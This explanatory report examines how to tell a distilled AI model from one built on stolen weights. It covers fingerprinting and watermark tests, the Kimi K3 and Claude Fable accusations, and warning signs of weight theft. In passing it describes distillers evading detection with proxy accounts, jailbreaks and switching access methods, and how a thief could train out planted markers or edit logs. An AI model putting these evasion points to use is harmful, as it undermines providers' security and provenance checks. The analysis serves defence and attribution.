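A company that gives copies of its weights to several partners could put different markers in each copy. A match would then identify the copy that leaked.

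Markers might also help separate derived models from distilled ones. Someone who distills a model by collecting its answers to ordinary questions is unlikely to ask the secret ones, so the distilled model should rarely learn the secret answers. The study did not test this.

### Applying the tests to Composer 2

The table compares the tests using the results above. None of the studies' main experiments examined distilled models as a separate group.

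| | Excess agreement | Training order | Planted markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect | First token of its answers to 500–3,000 prompts | Probabilities for many passages, or a very large number of answers | Answers to a few dozen secret questions |
| What else the tester needs | The supposed parent and suitable controls | The parent's training record and a reference model | Markers planted before the copying |
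| False positives | No guaranteed rate | Exact rate, set by the tester | Upper limit, which falls as the tester asks more questions |
| Largest model tested | 4 billion weights | 12 billion | 8 billion |
| Result after fine-tuning | Found 80–90% of derived models | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 | More than 60% of 8,192 markers survived |

Composer 2 has about 1.04 trillion weights, nearly 90 times as many as the largest of these models. The difference may not be a problem for the training-order test, since the larger Pythia models kept a clearer trace than the smaller ones. Results on small models are a weaker guide for the other two tests.

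Another difficulty is that Cursor adds its own instructions, tool descriptions and information about recent files to each request a customer sends to Composer 2. A tester who sends a bare passage therefore can't be sure what text the model is continuing. In the studies, testers queried the model directly.

Composer 2 would be an excellent model for trying the excess-agreement test. Its parent is known to be Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, and Cursor retrained it far more heavily than is usual for an open model. If the test missed the connection between the two models, a negative result for any other heavily retrained model would be very weak evidence that its developer had started from scratch.

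## Kimi K3 and Claude: telling distillation from stolen weights

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot, the company whose Kimi K2.5 Composer 2 was built on, released a larger model called Kimi K3. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.7 trillion weights and that Moonshot described it as competitive with Claude Fable 5. Fable, made by the American company Anthropic, was then the most advanced widely available model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts K3 within three points of Fable. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model that good until early 2027.

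Within a week, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. They described the collection of Claude's answers and produced no evidence that anyone had copied its weights. But a thief with the weights could also have made a model that resembles Claude, so the case is a useful test of whether outsiders can tell distillation from stolen weights. The difference also matters to Anthropic, which would need to find a break-in if its weights had been stolen, but watch its customers more closely if a rival had collected Claude's answers.

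### The accusation

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). His April memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), more broadly accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

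Distillation doesn't require the original model's weights, but much of the language about this case could easily make people think that Moonshot had copied Claude's. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called adversarial distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were trying to "reconstruct" American models' code.

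### A model that calls itself Claude

*Moonshot, Revisited* reports that users posted screenshots of K3 introducing itself as Claude. These screenshots are much weaker evidence than the model name that exposed Composer 2. That name appeared in Cursor's traffic because somebody at the company had used it to label a particular model, whereas a model's statement about itself is generated text and can be wrong.

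The survey *Some models don't identify with their official name* measured how often models identify themselves as another model by putting 56 short queries, such as "Who are you?", to each of 102 models in English and Chinese. According to its introduction, 36 models did so at least once, though its results section gives 38. One was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek in another. Few people would conclude from this that Anthropic had stolen DeepSeek's weights.

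A single slip is therefore weak evidence of distillation. Even if every distilled model made one and only a third of other models did, the likelihood ratio would be 3. The rate of slips is more informative. Kimi K2.5 named another model in 39% of its answers, the second-highest rate in the survey.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment that helps explain such answers. The researchers collected Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed any that mentioned a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. OLMo-3-32B, an open research model, then called itself Claude in 52.8% of its answers to questions about its identity, compared with 2.8% after the same training on answers written by people.

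Claude's style seems to have been the main cause. When the researchers had the answers rewritten in crude "caveman" English, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three models they tried. The researchers think models learn to associate Claude's style with its name from their original training text.

In this experiment, the models' claim to be Claude correctly indicated distillation, since they had trained on Claude's answers. But 1,000 answers to everyday questions were enough to produce the claim, and nobody could build a rival to Fable from those, so it can't show how much a company distilled. It is also a poor guide to which Claude model was used, because the fine-tuned models mostly named older, better-known versions instead of their teacher. The researchers ran each version of the experiment only once, and they too consider identity questions weak evidence.

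*Moonshot, Revisited* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 and concluded that it had trained on data from an older Claude model but not from Fable. He may be right, but if models tend to name older versions regardless of which version they trained on, the absence of references to Fable is only weak evidence that Moonshot didn't use it.

Another experiment, in July 2026, tested whether K3 had a separate Claude persona that it would switch to when told "You are Claude". The researchers gave this instruction to seven models. It raised the share of uncensored answers on sensitive Chinese topics from 17% to 85% in GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which also used more of Claude's typical phrases. K3 hardly changed. It used one of Claude's typical phrases about honesty in 11% of its replies with or without the instruction, compared with 88% for Claude Sonnet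 4.6.

K3 therefore doesn't seem to have a separate Claude persona. Moonshot may have trained it on so much Claude text that the text became part of its ordinary character, or on too little to have a lasting effect. A lightly modified copy of Claude would probably have sounded more like Claude. But the researchers compared K3 with Sonnet 4.6, not Fable, and heavy retraining could have changed a stolen copy's style.

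The evidence also disappeared quickly. On 17 July, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers to a direct question. Three days later, it did so in none of 40, so Moonshot had probably changed something in its service.

A model that started from stolen Claude weights would also call itself Claude until somebody trained it not to. A model is therefore about as likely to call itself Claude after distillation as after theft, so this behavior is almost useless for telling the two apart.

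### What Bessent's "watermarks" could mean

On 21 July Bessent said on Fox Business that "we are finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese ones. In the remarks MeriTalk reports, he didn't explain what the watermarks were, which models had them or how anyone had found them. He may have been using the word loosely for habits such as K3 calling itself Claude, or he may have meant planted markers, such as answers a model has been trained to give to secret questions.

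In AI, a watermark is usually a hidden statistical pattern in text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the weather that could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". A model normally uses a random number to choose between such words. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether a long enough text follows the pattern.

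Anthropic announced this watermark on 14 August, four weeks after K3's release. It said future models would have it first and older ones would get it over the following months. Unless Anthropic had used it earlier without saying so, Bessent can't have meant that K3 had picked it up from Fable. Google had already tested a similar watermark on some of its Gemini traffic, so a Chinese model could have picked up that one.

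The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports on another candidate, code that Anthropic had put into its programming tool. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, called it an experiment, begun in March, against unauthorised resellers and distillation. Such flags could help Anthropic recognise who was using Claude, but they seem unlikely to end up in a rival's model.

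Even a genuine text watermark in K3's answers would suggest distillation more than stolen weights. The provider's software applies the watermark while choosing each word, so it isn't in the weights. A thief who ran the stolen weights with other software would get unmarked text. The watermark also wouldn't prove that Moonshot had queried the American model directly, because people post a lot of AI-written text online, and any developer might collect it.

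### Antidistillation fingerprinting

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the watermark. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to strengthen this effect so that a provider could prove distillation. They call the provider's model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. Their method builds on an earlier one, which works as follows:

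1. Before the teacher picks each token, a secret key and the last two tokens divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
2. The provider's software makes the teacher favour green tokens.
3. A student trained on the answers learns some of this preference.
4. The provider later gives the suspect model the beginnings of many texts and measures how often it continues with a green token.

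A model that has never been exposed to the key's effects should pick green tokens half the time. If g is the suspect's share of green tokens over n different beginnings, an upper limit for the p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

A green share of 52% over 1,000 beginnings gives a p-value of 0.45, which is no evidence. The same share over 10,000 gives about 0.0003.

The earlier method raises every green token by the same amount, including odd choices that spoil the text and a student is unlikely to learn. Xu and colleagues instead use a small third model as a proxy for the unknown student. If the proxy gives a token probability q and gives all green tokens a total probability L, the adjustment is q(1 − L) for a green token and −qL for a red one.

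Suppose L is 0.6. A green token to which the proxy gives a probability of 0.4 gets an adjustment of +0.16, while a green token with a probability of 0.001 gets only +0.0004. A red token with a probability of 0.3 gets −0.18. The provider multiplies each adjustment by a chosen strength. The marks therefore go mostly on words that the student would already be likely to produce, which it learns more easily.

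In the most realistic test, the researchers could see only the student's answers, and the student was a different model from the proxy. They trained 100 students on marked answers to school maths problems and 100 on unmarked answers. The new method detected 55% of the students trained on marked answers without flagging any of the others. The earlier method detected 24%. With only 100 students trained on unmarked answers, the true false-positive rate at that threshold could still be about 3%, but the formula guarantees a limit on that rate for a tester who fixes a p-value in advance.

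When the teacher marked its answers strongly enough to reach this detection rate, it got only 67% of the maths problems right, compared with around 80% at a weaker setting. Few customers would accept that loss of accuracy, so a provider would probably mark only the answers it sends to suspected distillers. If the distiller also has unmarked answers from other accounts, the evidence weakens, and it largely disappears when the marked share is small.

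The students also had only about 3 billion weights, and K3 has roughly 900 times as many. They were fine-tuned only on the teacher's answers, which would be a small part of the training of a model like K3. The method might work on large models, but these results don't show that it would have caught Moonshot.

### Was there enough time?

Anthropic launched Fable in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 15 days before K3's release.

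Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of Snorkel AI, thought this was far too short. "There's just not even frankly time, right?" he told TechCrunch, as SiliconANGLE reports. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, also writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that, given the dates, Fable probably had no impact on K3.

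Hancock counted from 1 July, which left out the few days Fable was available in June. Even with those days, Moonshot could have used Fable for at most about 26 days before K3 came out. That is too short to train a model of K3's size mainly on Fable's answers, but Moonshot could have added some of them near the end of training.

Collecting the answers would probably have been the easy part. Lambert puts the usual size of a distillation set at about a million prompts. Over 26 days, that is about 38,000 a day. Anthropic has described a single reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts, which could have handled that volume with two prompts a day from each account. It would have been harder to filter the answers, train on them and finish the long work that normally follows training, all before 16 July.

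As with the Toshiba machine tools, the dates limit only how much the suspected source could have contributed, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer. The dates also don't rule out stolen weights, because an intruder might have copied Fable before its launch. But the lack of time for distillation doesn't make a break-in likely, since older Claude models and Moonshot's own research could also explain K3.

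### Evidence from the provider's side

Providers can see who queries their models, which outsiders can't learn from the finished product. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which it says used hundreds of accounts. This traffic focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and tasks in which Claude uses other software. The report says Moonshot later tried to extract Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering.

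Anthropic linked the accounts to Moonshot through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is much more specific than K3's outputs about its own identity. But Anthropic published only a summary, so outsiders can't check the match or how Anthropic counted the exchanges. The announcement also came out months before Fable and K3, so it is good evidence that Moonshot had collected answers from older Claude models, but it isn't evidence about whether Moonshot collected any from Fable.

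Attribution would have been harder without the metadata, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and many people there use resellers. Lawfare describes "transfer stations", which pass on queries and hide where they came from. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70–90% less than the official price. Heavy traffic from a transfer station is therefore weak evidence that an AI company sent it. Anthropic looks for very similar prompts that arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts, a pattern hobbyists are unlikely to produce.

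On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the accusation about Fable more official by publishing a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory states that Moonshot extracted data from Fable 5 to train K3, and from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies list 18 American models that Moonshot distilled, using millions of queries. Neither article gives a separate query count for Fable, the figure that would help most in judging the timing objection.

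The agencies may well have seen records they can't publish, and three of them signed the same claim. Their agreement is still weaker support than three separate investigations would be, because they could all have relied on the same data from Anthropic. The advisory is also cautious about Beijing's role, describing the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this wording is an inference and falls well short of saying the government directed them.

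The agencies advise providers to degrade the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

Moonshot has said very little. SiliconANGLE reported in July that the company had not commented, and The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered its questions about the advisory. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the July accusation "entirely unfounded".

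China's commerce ministry gave a longer reply on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its spokesperson says that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and mentions the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. Hancock and Lambert make the same timing argument, which applies only to the newest models.

The ministry also says that many American companies distill Chinese models. At least one has done so openly. Gordon reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids what it accuses Moonshot of doing.

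### Access and benefit

The two sides often seem to contradict each other because they are answering different questions. Kratsios and the agencies mainly claim that Moonshot obtained Fable's answers and used them for K3. Lambert mostly discusses how much those answers improved K3. Both could be right if Moonshot used some Fable answers but gained little from them.

| Claim | Published support | Main objection |
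|---|---|---|
| Moonshot collected answers from older Claude models | Anthropic's account and query counts | China's general denial |
| Moonshot collected answers from Fable | Statements by US officials and agencies | China's general denial |
| Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers | The same statements | Too little time |
| Distillation explains much of K3's ability | No measurement | Most of the work comes afterwards |
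| K3 started from stolen Claude weights | None | None needed so far |

Lambert accepts that Chinese companies train on Claude's answers, and thinks this is why their models sometimes claim to be Claude. He says the answers help mainly in an early stage called supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, and are most useful when a company moves into a subject where its own models are weak, such as advanced physics. The developer then has to generate and filter more examples and put the model through a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that the share of a model's ability that comes from distillation has shrunk as the reinforcement learning stage has grown.

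He also doubts that anyone could afford to use Fable as a teacher throughout reinforcement learning. Gordon puts Fable's price at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $500,000, a small sum for a company that raised $2 billion in May. But reinforcement learning can require far more text. Lambert also writes that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and that open research projects have often got better results from smaller ones.

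Lambert also argues, in a podcast quoted by SiliconANGLE, that if distillation were enough, everyone could catch up with K3 by training on its answers, but they haven't caught up. This is a convincing argument that distillation alone didn't produce K3. It is a weaker argument that distillation didn't help, because most companies lack Moonshot's engineers and computers. The Gillis made a similar point about stolen fighter designs.

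Neither company has measured how much Claude's answers helped. Moonshot could train two versions of a smaller model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare them. Anthropic could run a similar experiment with its own models. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit. Moonshot's 3.4 million is more than the million prompts that Lambert considers typical, but an exchange may be only one step in a longer task, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how many of the answers it kept.

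### Comparing K3's weights with Claude's

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, according to the British and American governments' AI testing institutes (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). With those weights, Anthropic could privately compare K3 with Fable and older Claude models.

That comparison would distinguish between the two explanations far better than any of K3's answers could. Zhu and colleagues' test for altered models would probably find a connection if Moonshot had started from Claude's weights, but not if it had only trained on Claude's answers. K3's large size and different design would make the comparison harder, but Anthropic has good reason to try it.

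A negative result would be strong evidence that K3 is not a retrained copy of Claude, but much weaker evidence that Moonshot never had Claude's weights. A thief can run a stolen model in private, collect its answers and distill them into a new model that starts from random weights. The comparison would then find no match, and the provider's logs would contain none of the queries.

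## What could reveal stolen weights and what could stay hidden

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a rival or foreign government stole its model weights. Outsiders therefore have no known example of a rival's product after such a theft, so any list of warning signs is partly guesswork.

A hypothetical case can still show which signs are worth looking for. Suppose a developer finds traces of an intruder near the servers that hold its weights, but can't tell whether the intruder copied them. Six months later, a rival releases a much better model. Most of the signs the developer might look for are weaker evidence of theft than they seem, and a careful thief might leave none.

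### What the public record contains

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that insiders believe hostile states regularly steal the weights of leading models. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI for this claim but gives no example with it. It does describe the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing more than two thousand pages of AI trade secrets. Those pages included valuable information on how Google runs its AI data centres, but that information is not a model. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the warning that American agencies published in September concerns distillation.

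The closest public case is probably Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, but the leaker posted it online, so nobody had to infer the leak from a rival's product.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, since victims may not know about a theft or may prefer to keep quiet. It also leaves the developer without a base rate. Suppose the developer judges from the traces alone that there is a 10% chance the intruder took the weights. Someone else could reasonably say 3% or 30%.

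### The sharp improvement

Suppose the odds of a theft are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If a jump in quality is twice as likely after a theft as without one, seeing that jump raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The developer should worry more, but theft is still much less likely than not.

A ratio of 2 may even be too high, because rivals often improve sharply. Mahmood cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. A rival seven months behind at the time of the break-in would be expected to match the victim's then-current model about seven months later, even if it stole nothing.

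A company can also improve a model greatly without training a new one from scratch. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses the loss that models reach in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Most of that gain presumably came from reinforcement learning. A rival that had just learned to do reinforcement learning well could produce a sudden jump in ability from a model it already owned.

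If a rival releases a better model six months after a break-in, it has had time either to build on the stolen weights or to train the model independently. A thief could start modifying the weights within days, and DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took less than two months. A release one week after the break-in would be more informative, because the rival would almost certainly have been working on the model before the theft.

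### Matching dimensions and vocabulary

A model's internal dimensions include its number of layers and the length of the lists of numbers that pass between them. A thief who builds a product directly on stolen weights would probably keep most of these dimensions, because changing them means rebuilding and retraining parts of the model. A company that distills a model has no such reason to match the original's dimensions, so a match is some evidence for stolen weights over distillation.

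But unrelated models often match too. Solar Open, GLM-4.5-Air and Microsoft's Phi all use lists of 4,096 numbers. Some companies also publish their designs in detail. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, gives the equations for the model's attention and experts, so another laboratory could train a model of the same design from random weights.

The number of tokens in a model's vocabulary is similarly weak evidence. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 129,280 for DeepSeek-V3, 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 131,072 for Apertus, a Swiss model. All three are multiples of 128, which are convenient for the chips that do the calculations, so developers choose from a limited set of sizes. Apertus's developers also used a vocabulary that Mistral had published, although they trained the model themselves.

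A vocabulary's entries are much more arbitrary than its size. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, included "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. OpenAI published that vocabulary, so anyone could reuse it. If the victim had kept its own vocabulary secret, and the rival's contained the same odd entries in the same order, the match would be hard to explain innocently. Even then, the rival might have obtained only the vocabulary, which is a small file separate from the weights.

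Dimensions are also least useful when they are easiest to check, because a victim who can read them from a rival's published weights can also compare the weights themselves, which is far better evidence. If the weights are secret, the victim may have to guess the dimensions from the model's speed and price.

### Quirks of a model that nobody outside could use

Developers often use models internally that they never release. Suppose the victim's unreleased model always gives the same odd wrong answer to an obscure question, and the rival's new model gives that answer too. The rival can't have learned it through ordinary distillation, because it couldn't query the unreleased model. A match like this is the most promising of the three kinds of sign.

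The victim would first have to check whether the other company could have acquired the quirk without stealing the weights. Developers often train released models partly on the answers of internal ones, which could pass the quirk to a model anyone can query. Outside testers or early customers may have used the internal model. The quirk might also come from training data that both companies bought from the same supplier.

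Text from internal models also sometimes reaches the public. In October 2026 Anthropic published a mathematical paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which is labelled as mostly AI-generated and concerns a discovery by an internal research model. Any company could train on the paper, and its licence allows reuse. Training on one paper is unlikely to transfer much, but it could easily pass on a phrase the internal model often uses.

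Even if the victim rules all of this out, a quirk might show only that the intruder used the internal model. Someone inside the network could have sent it thousands of questions and taken the answers, which would be a serious theft but not a theft of weights. Many shared quirks on unrelated subjects would make this less likely, since the intruder would have had to ask about all of those subjects.

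A quirk can also help date a stolen copy. If the quirk existed for only three weeks before the victim's engineers corrected it, a copy with the quirk must come from a version saved in those weeks, much as the pictures in Su Bin's F-35 test plan helped to date his copy.

### More ability than the rival's chips should allow

A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model. If a rival's model seems too good for the computing power the rival had, one explanation is that someone else trained it. To make this argument, an analyst has to estimate how much computing power such a model requires and how much the rival had, and outsiders have been badly wrong about both.

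The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek put its training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending, several hundred times as much. But according to DeepSeek's report, the figure covers only the official training and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Some accounts also attach the figure to the wrong model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives roughly $6 million as the reported cost of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, the month after V3's report.

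The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million, close to the reported figure. The match shows that the figure is consistent with the model's size, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek really used that many chip-hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that anyone can verify the size of a published model, but not how much text its developer trained it on.

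Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepts the $6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 but disputes the comparison with American models. He writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considers somewhat better, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, the gap is about fivefold. He estimates that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the American models by a factor of perhaps two. A model costing an eighth as much as year-old American ones would therefore have been normal. Amodei was defending export controls on chips and runs a competitor, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but he does know what his own company spent.

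DeepSeek probably also had far more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. Amodei mentions reports of about 50,000, though he couldn't confirm them. Just Security lists ways Chinese companies get computing power that outsiders may not see, including smuggled chips, cloud services in third countries and data carried to computer clusters in South-East Asia. A rival's known computing power is therefore closer to a minimum than to its total.

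Outsiders can overestimate the computing power a good model requires. According to Faisal, Kaplan's December 2026 article disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes careful estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he cut that to about 25,000. He also noted that the largest Claude models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, because the disclosure covered only "most" models.

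Before the disclosure, someone relying on estimates like these might have concluded that a rival with 25,000 chips could not have made such a model without stealing. The victim knows what it needed to build its own model, so it is more likely to err by assuming that the rival needed as much.

Suppose the rival seems to have had an eighth of the computing power the victim used. At Amodei's rate of fourfold improvement a year, six months of better methods would halve the computing power required. If the rival had twice as many chips as the victim knew about, the gap would halve again. The rival could close the remaining twofold gap with one good idea of its own, since Amodei writes that laboratories sometimes find improvements worth a factor of two. None of these assumptions is far-fetched, and together they would explain the eightfold gap without any theft.

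A real gap between a model's ability and its developer's computing power would point to outside help of some kind more than to stolen weights in particular. Distillation could also produce such a gap, as could stolen techniques like those in Ding's documents. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation and AI-generated training data among the reasons why computing power has become a poorer guide to ability.

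The victim also shouldn't treat this sign as fully separate evidence from the sharp improvement, because both depend mainly on how good the rival's new model is. A hundredfold gap, with reliable figures for the rival's chips, would be stronger evidence, but nobody has published such a case.

### Two refutations in ten days

A rare ability that appears at two companies at almost the same time can look even more suspicious than an efficient model. A case in October 2026 involved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. It held that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

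In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the same hypothesis, which researchers had relied on for decades. Anthropic writes that an internal Claude model found the core of its refutation on 16 October, without human input. OpenAI announced a refutation by its own model on 26 October, and Anthropic's paper came out the next day. If either company had found an intruder in its network that September, the other's result would have looked like strong evidence of theft.

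The two results are also alike in that both algorithms avoid random choices and count all the solutions to a problem instead of just checking whether one exists. These resemblances are probably functional, since a method that works may lead naturally to both features. Matching details in the construction would be more revealing. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's choice of parameters that the faster version of its algorithm tries every possibility for any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. If Anthropic's algorithm had exactly the same threshold for no mathematical reason, that would be worth investigating.

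Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent. Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for this, but neither has accused the other, and the timing has a good ordinary explanation. Both companies had very capable models that had learned from the same published research, and once such models can solve a problem, two of them may well solve it in the same month.

One coincidence can't show how often companies independently reach similar results at nearly the same time. People noticed this one because the dates were so close, and a fair estimate must also include the striking results that only one company has produced. Still, the coincidence is a good reason not to assume that only theft could explain near-simultaneous success.

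### When nothing shows

A rival may have stolen a developer's weights even if its own models improve at the usual pace and contain nothing suspicious, because a thief has several ways to use weights without putting them into a product.

An intelligence service could run the stolen model on its own computers for hacking, surveillance or military planning, and never give it to a company. Mahmood considers this kind of use cheap and immediate. Engineers could study the weights for clues to how the victim trained them. A company could also train a new model from random weights and use the stolen one to write training examples, grade answers or help with programming. Neither a comparison of the two models' weights nor the victim's query logs would reveal that help.

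The probabilities in the table are invented, and each case starts from the 10% suspicion. A "specific sign" is something like a shared quirk or a match in the weights. The general improvement doesn't count as one.

| Finding | Probability if the weights were stolen | Probability if they were not | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp improvement | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| A specific sign | 30% | 2% | 63% |
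| No specific sign | 70% | 98% | 7% |

For the last row, the likelihood ratio is 70/98, or about 0.71, which changes odds of 1 to 9 into about 1 to 12.6. A thorough search that finds nothing therefore lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%, so the developer has almost as much reason to worry as before.

The 70% could arise if there is a 40% chance that a thief would release a model built on the weights and a 75% chance that the victim would then find a specific sign. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of a sign after a theft, which leaves a 70% chance of silence. If the victim's tests never missed a released copy, silence would still follow 60% of thefts, and the 10% would fall to 6.4% instead of about 7.4%. Better tests make a positive result more convincing, but they do little to make silence reassuring, because most silence after a theft comes from thieves who never release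 anything.

If the rival's model has improved sharply and a search then finds nothing, applying both ratios gives a risk of about 14%. This is probably a little too high. A sharp improvement makes it more likely that any stolen weights are in the released model, where a search could find them, so a clean search is then stronger evidence against theft.

The passage of time also gives a little evidence. A thief who wanted to sell a product would probably release it within a year or two, before the weights were out of date. Three years without such a product would make that kind of theft less likely, but would be little evidence about whether an intelligence service had stolen the weights.

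### What a developer could prepare

**Access logs** would probably help most, because they are direct evidence of whether anything was taken. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills about a terabyte, and moving that much data is hard to hide if somebody is recording the traffic. Suppose complete logs would reveal such a transfer in 90% of thefts and falsely suggest one in 1% of other cases. Clean logs would then reduce a 10% probability of theft to about 1%, which no study of the rival's products could do. The State Department caught the 2023 Microsoft intrusion only because it had paid for a better log. A patient intruder might still copy the file in small pieces over several months, so the developer would have to keep the logs at least that long.

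**Training records** help show which model came first and allow more reliable tests. With saved checkpoints, the victim can show how its model developed and find which version a copy most resembles. If it also recorded the order of its training text, it can run the training-order test, which has a known false-positive rate. A developer that discards these records after training can't recreate them if it later suspects theft.

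**Planted markers** can turn a vague resemblance into a strong one. If a match had a likelihood ratio of 300, like the copied drafting error in the invented aircraft example, it would raise a 10% suspicion to about 97%. If the developer couldn't rule out that the list of markers had leaked, the ratio might be only 10, and the probability would rise to only about 53%. Keeping the list secret therefore matters more than adding markers.

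Markers are especially useful in models that the developer never releases, since no customer could have come across the answers. Putting a different set of markers in each stored copy could also show which server to investigate. But the markers would probably be lost if the thief used the stolen model only to train a new one.

Before any break-in, the developer can make a dated list of its internal model's strangest answers and check that its released models and other companies' models don't give them. This takes very little effort, and, as with planted markers, investigators then know in advance what to look for.

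The developer should keep the list of markers and the logs away from the network that holds the weights. An intruder who finds the list can train the model to stop producing them, and one who can edit the logs can remove the record of the transfer.
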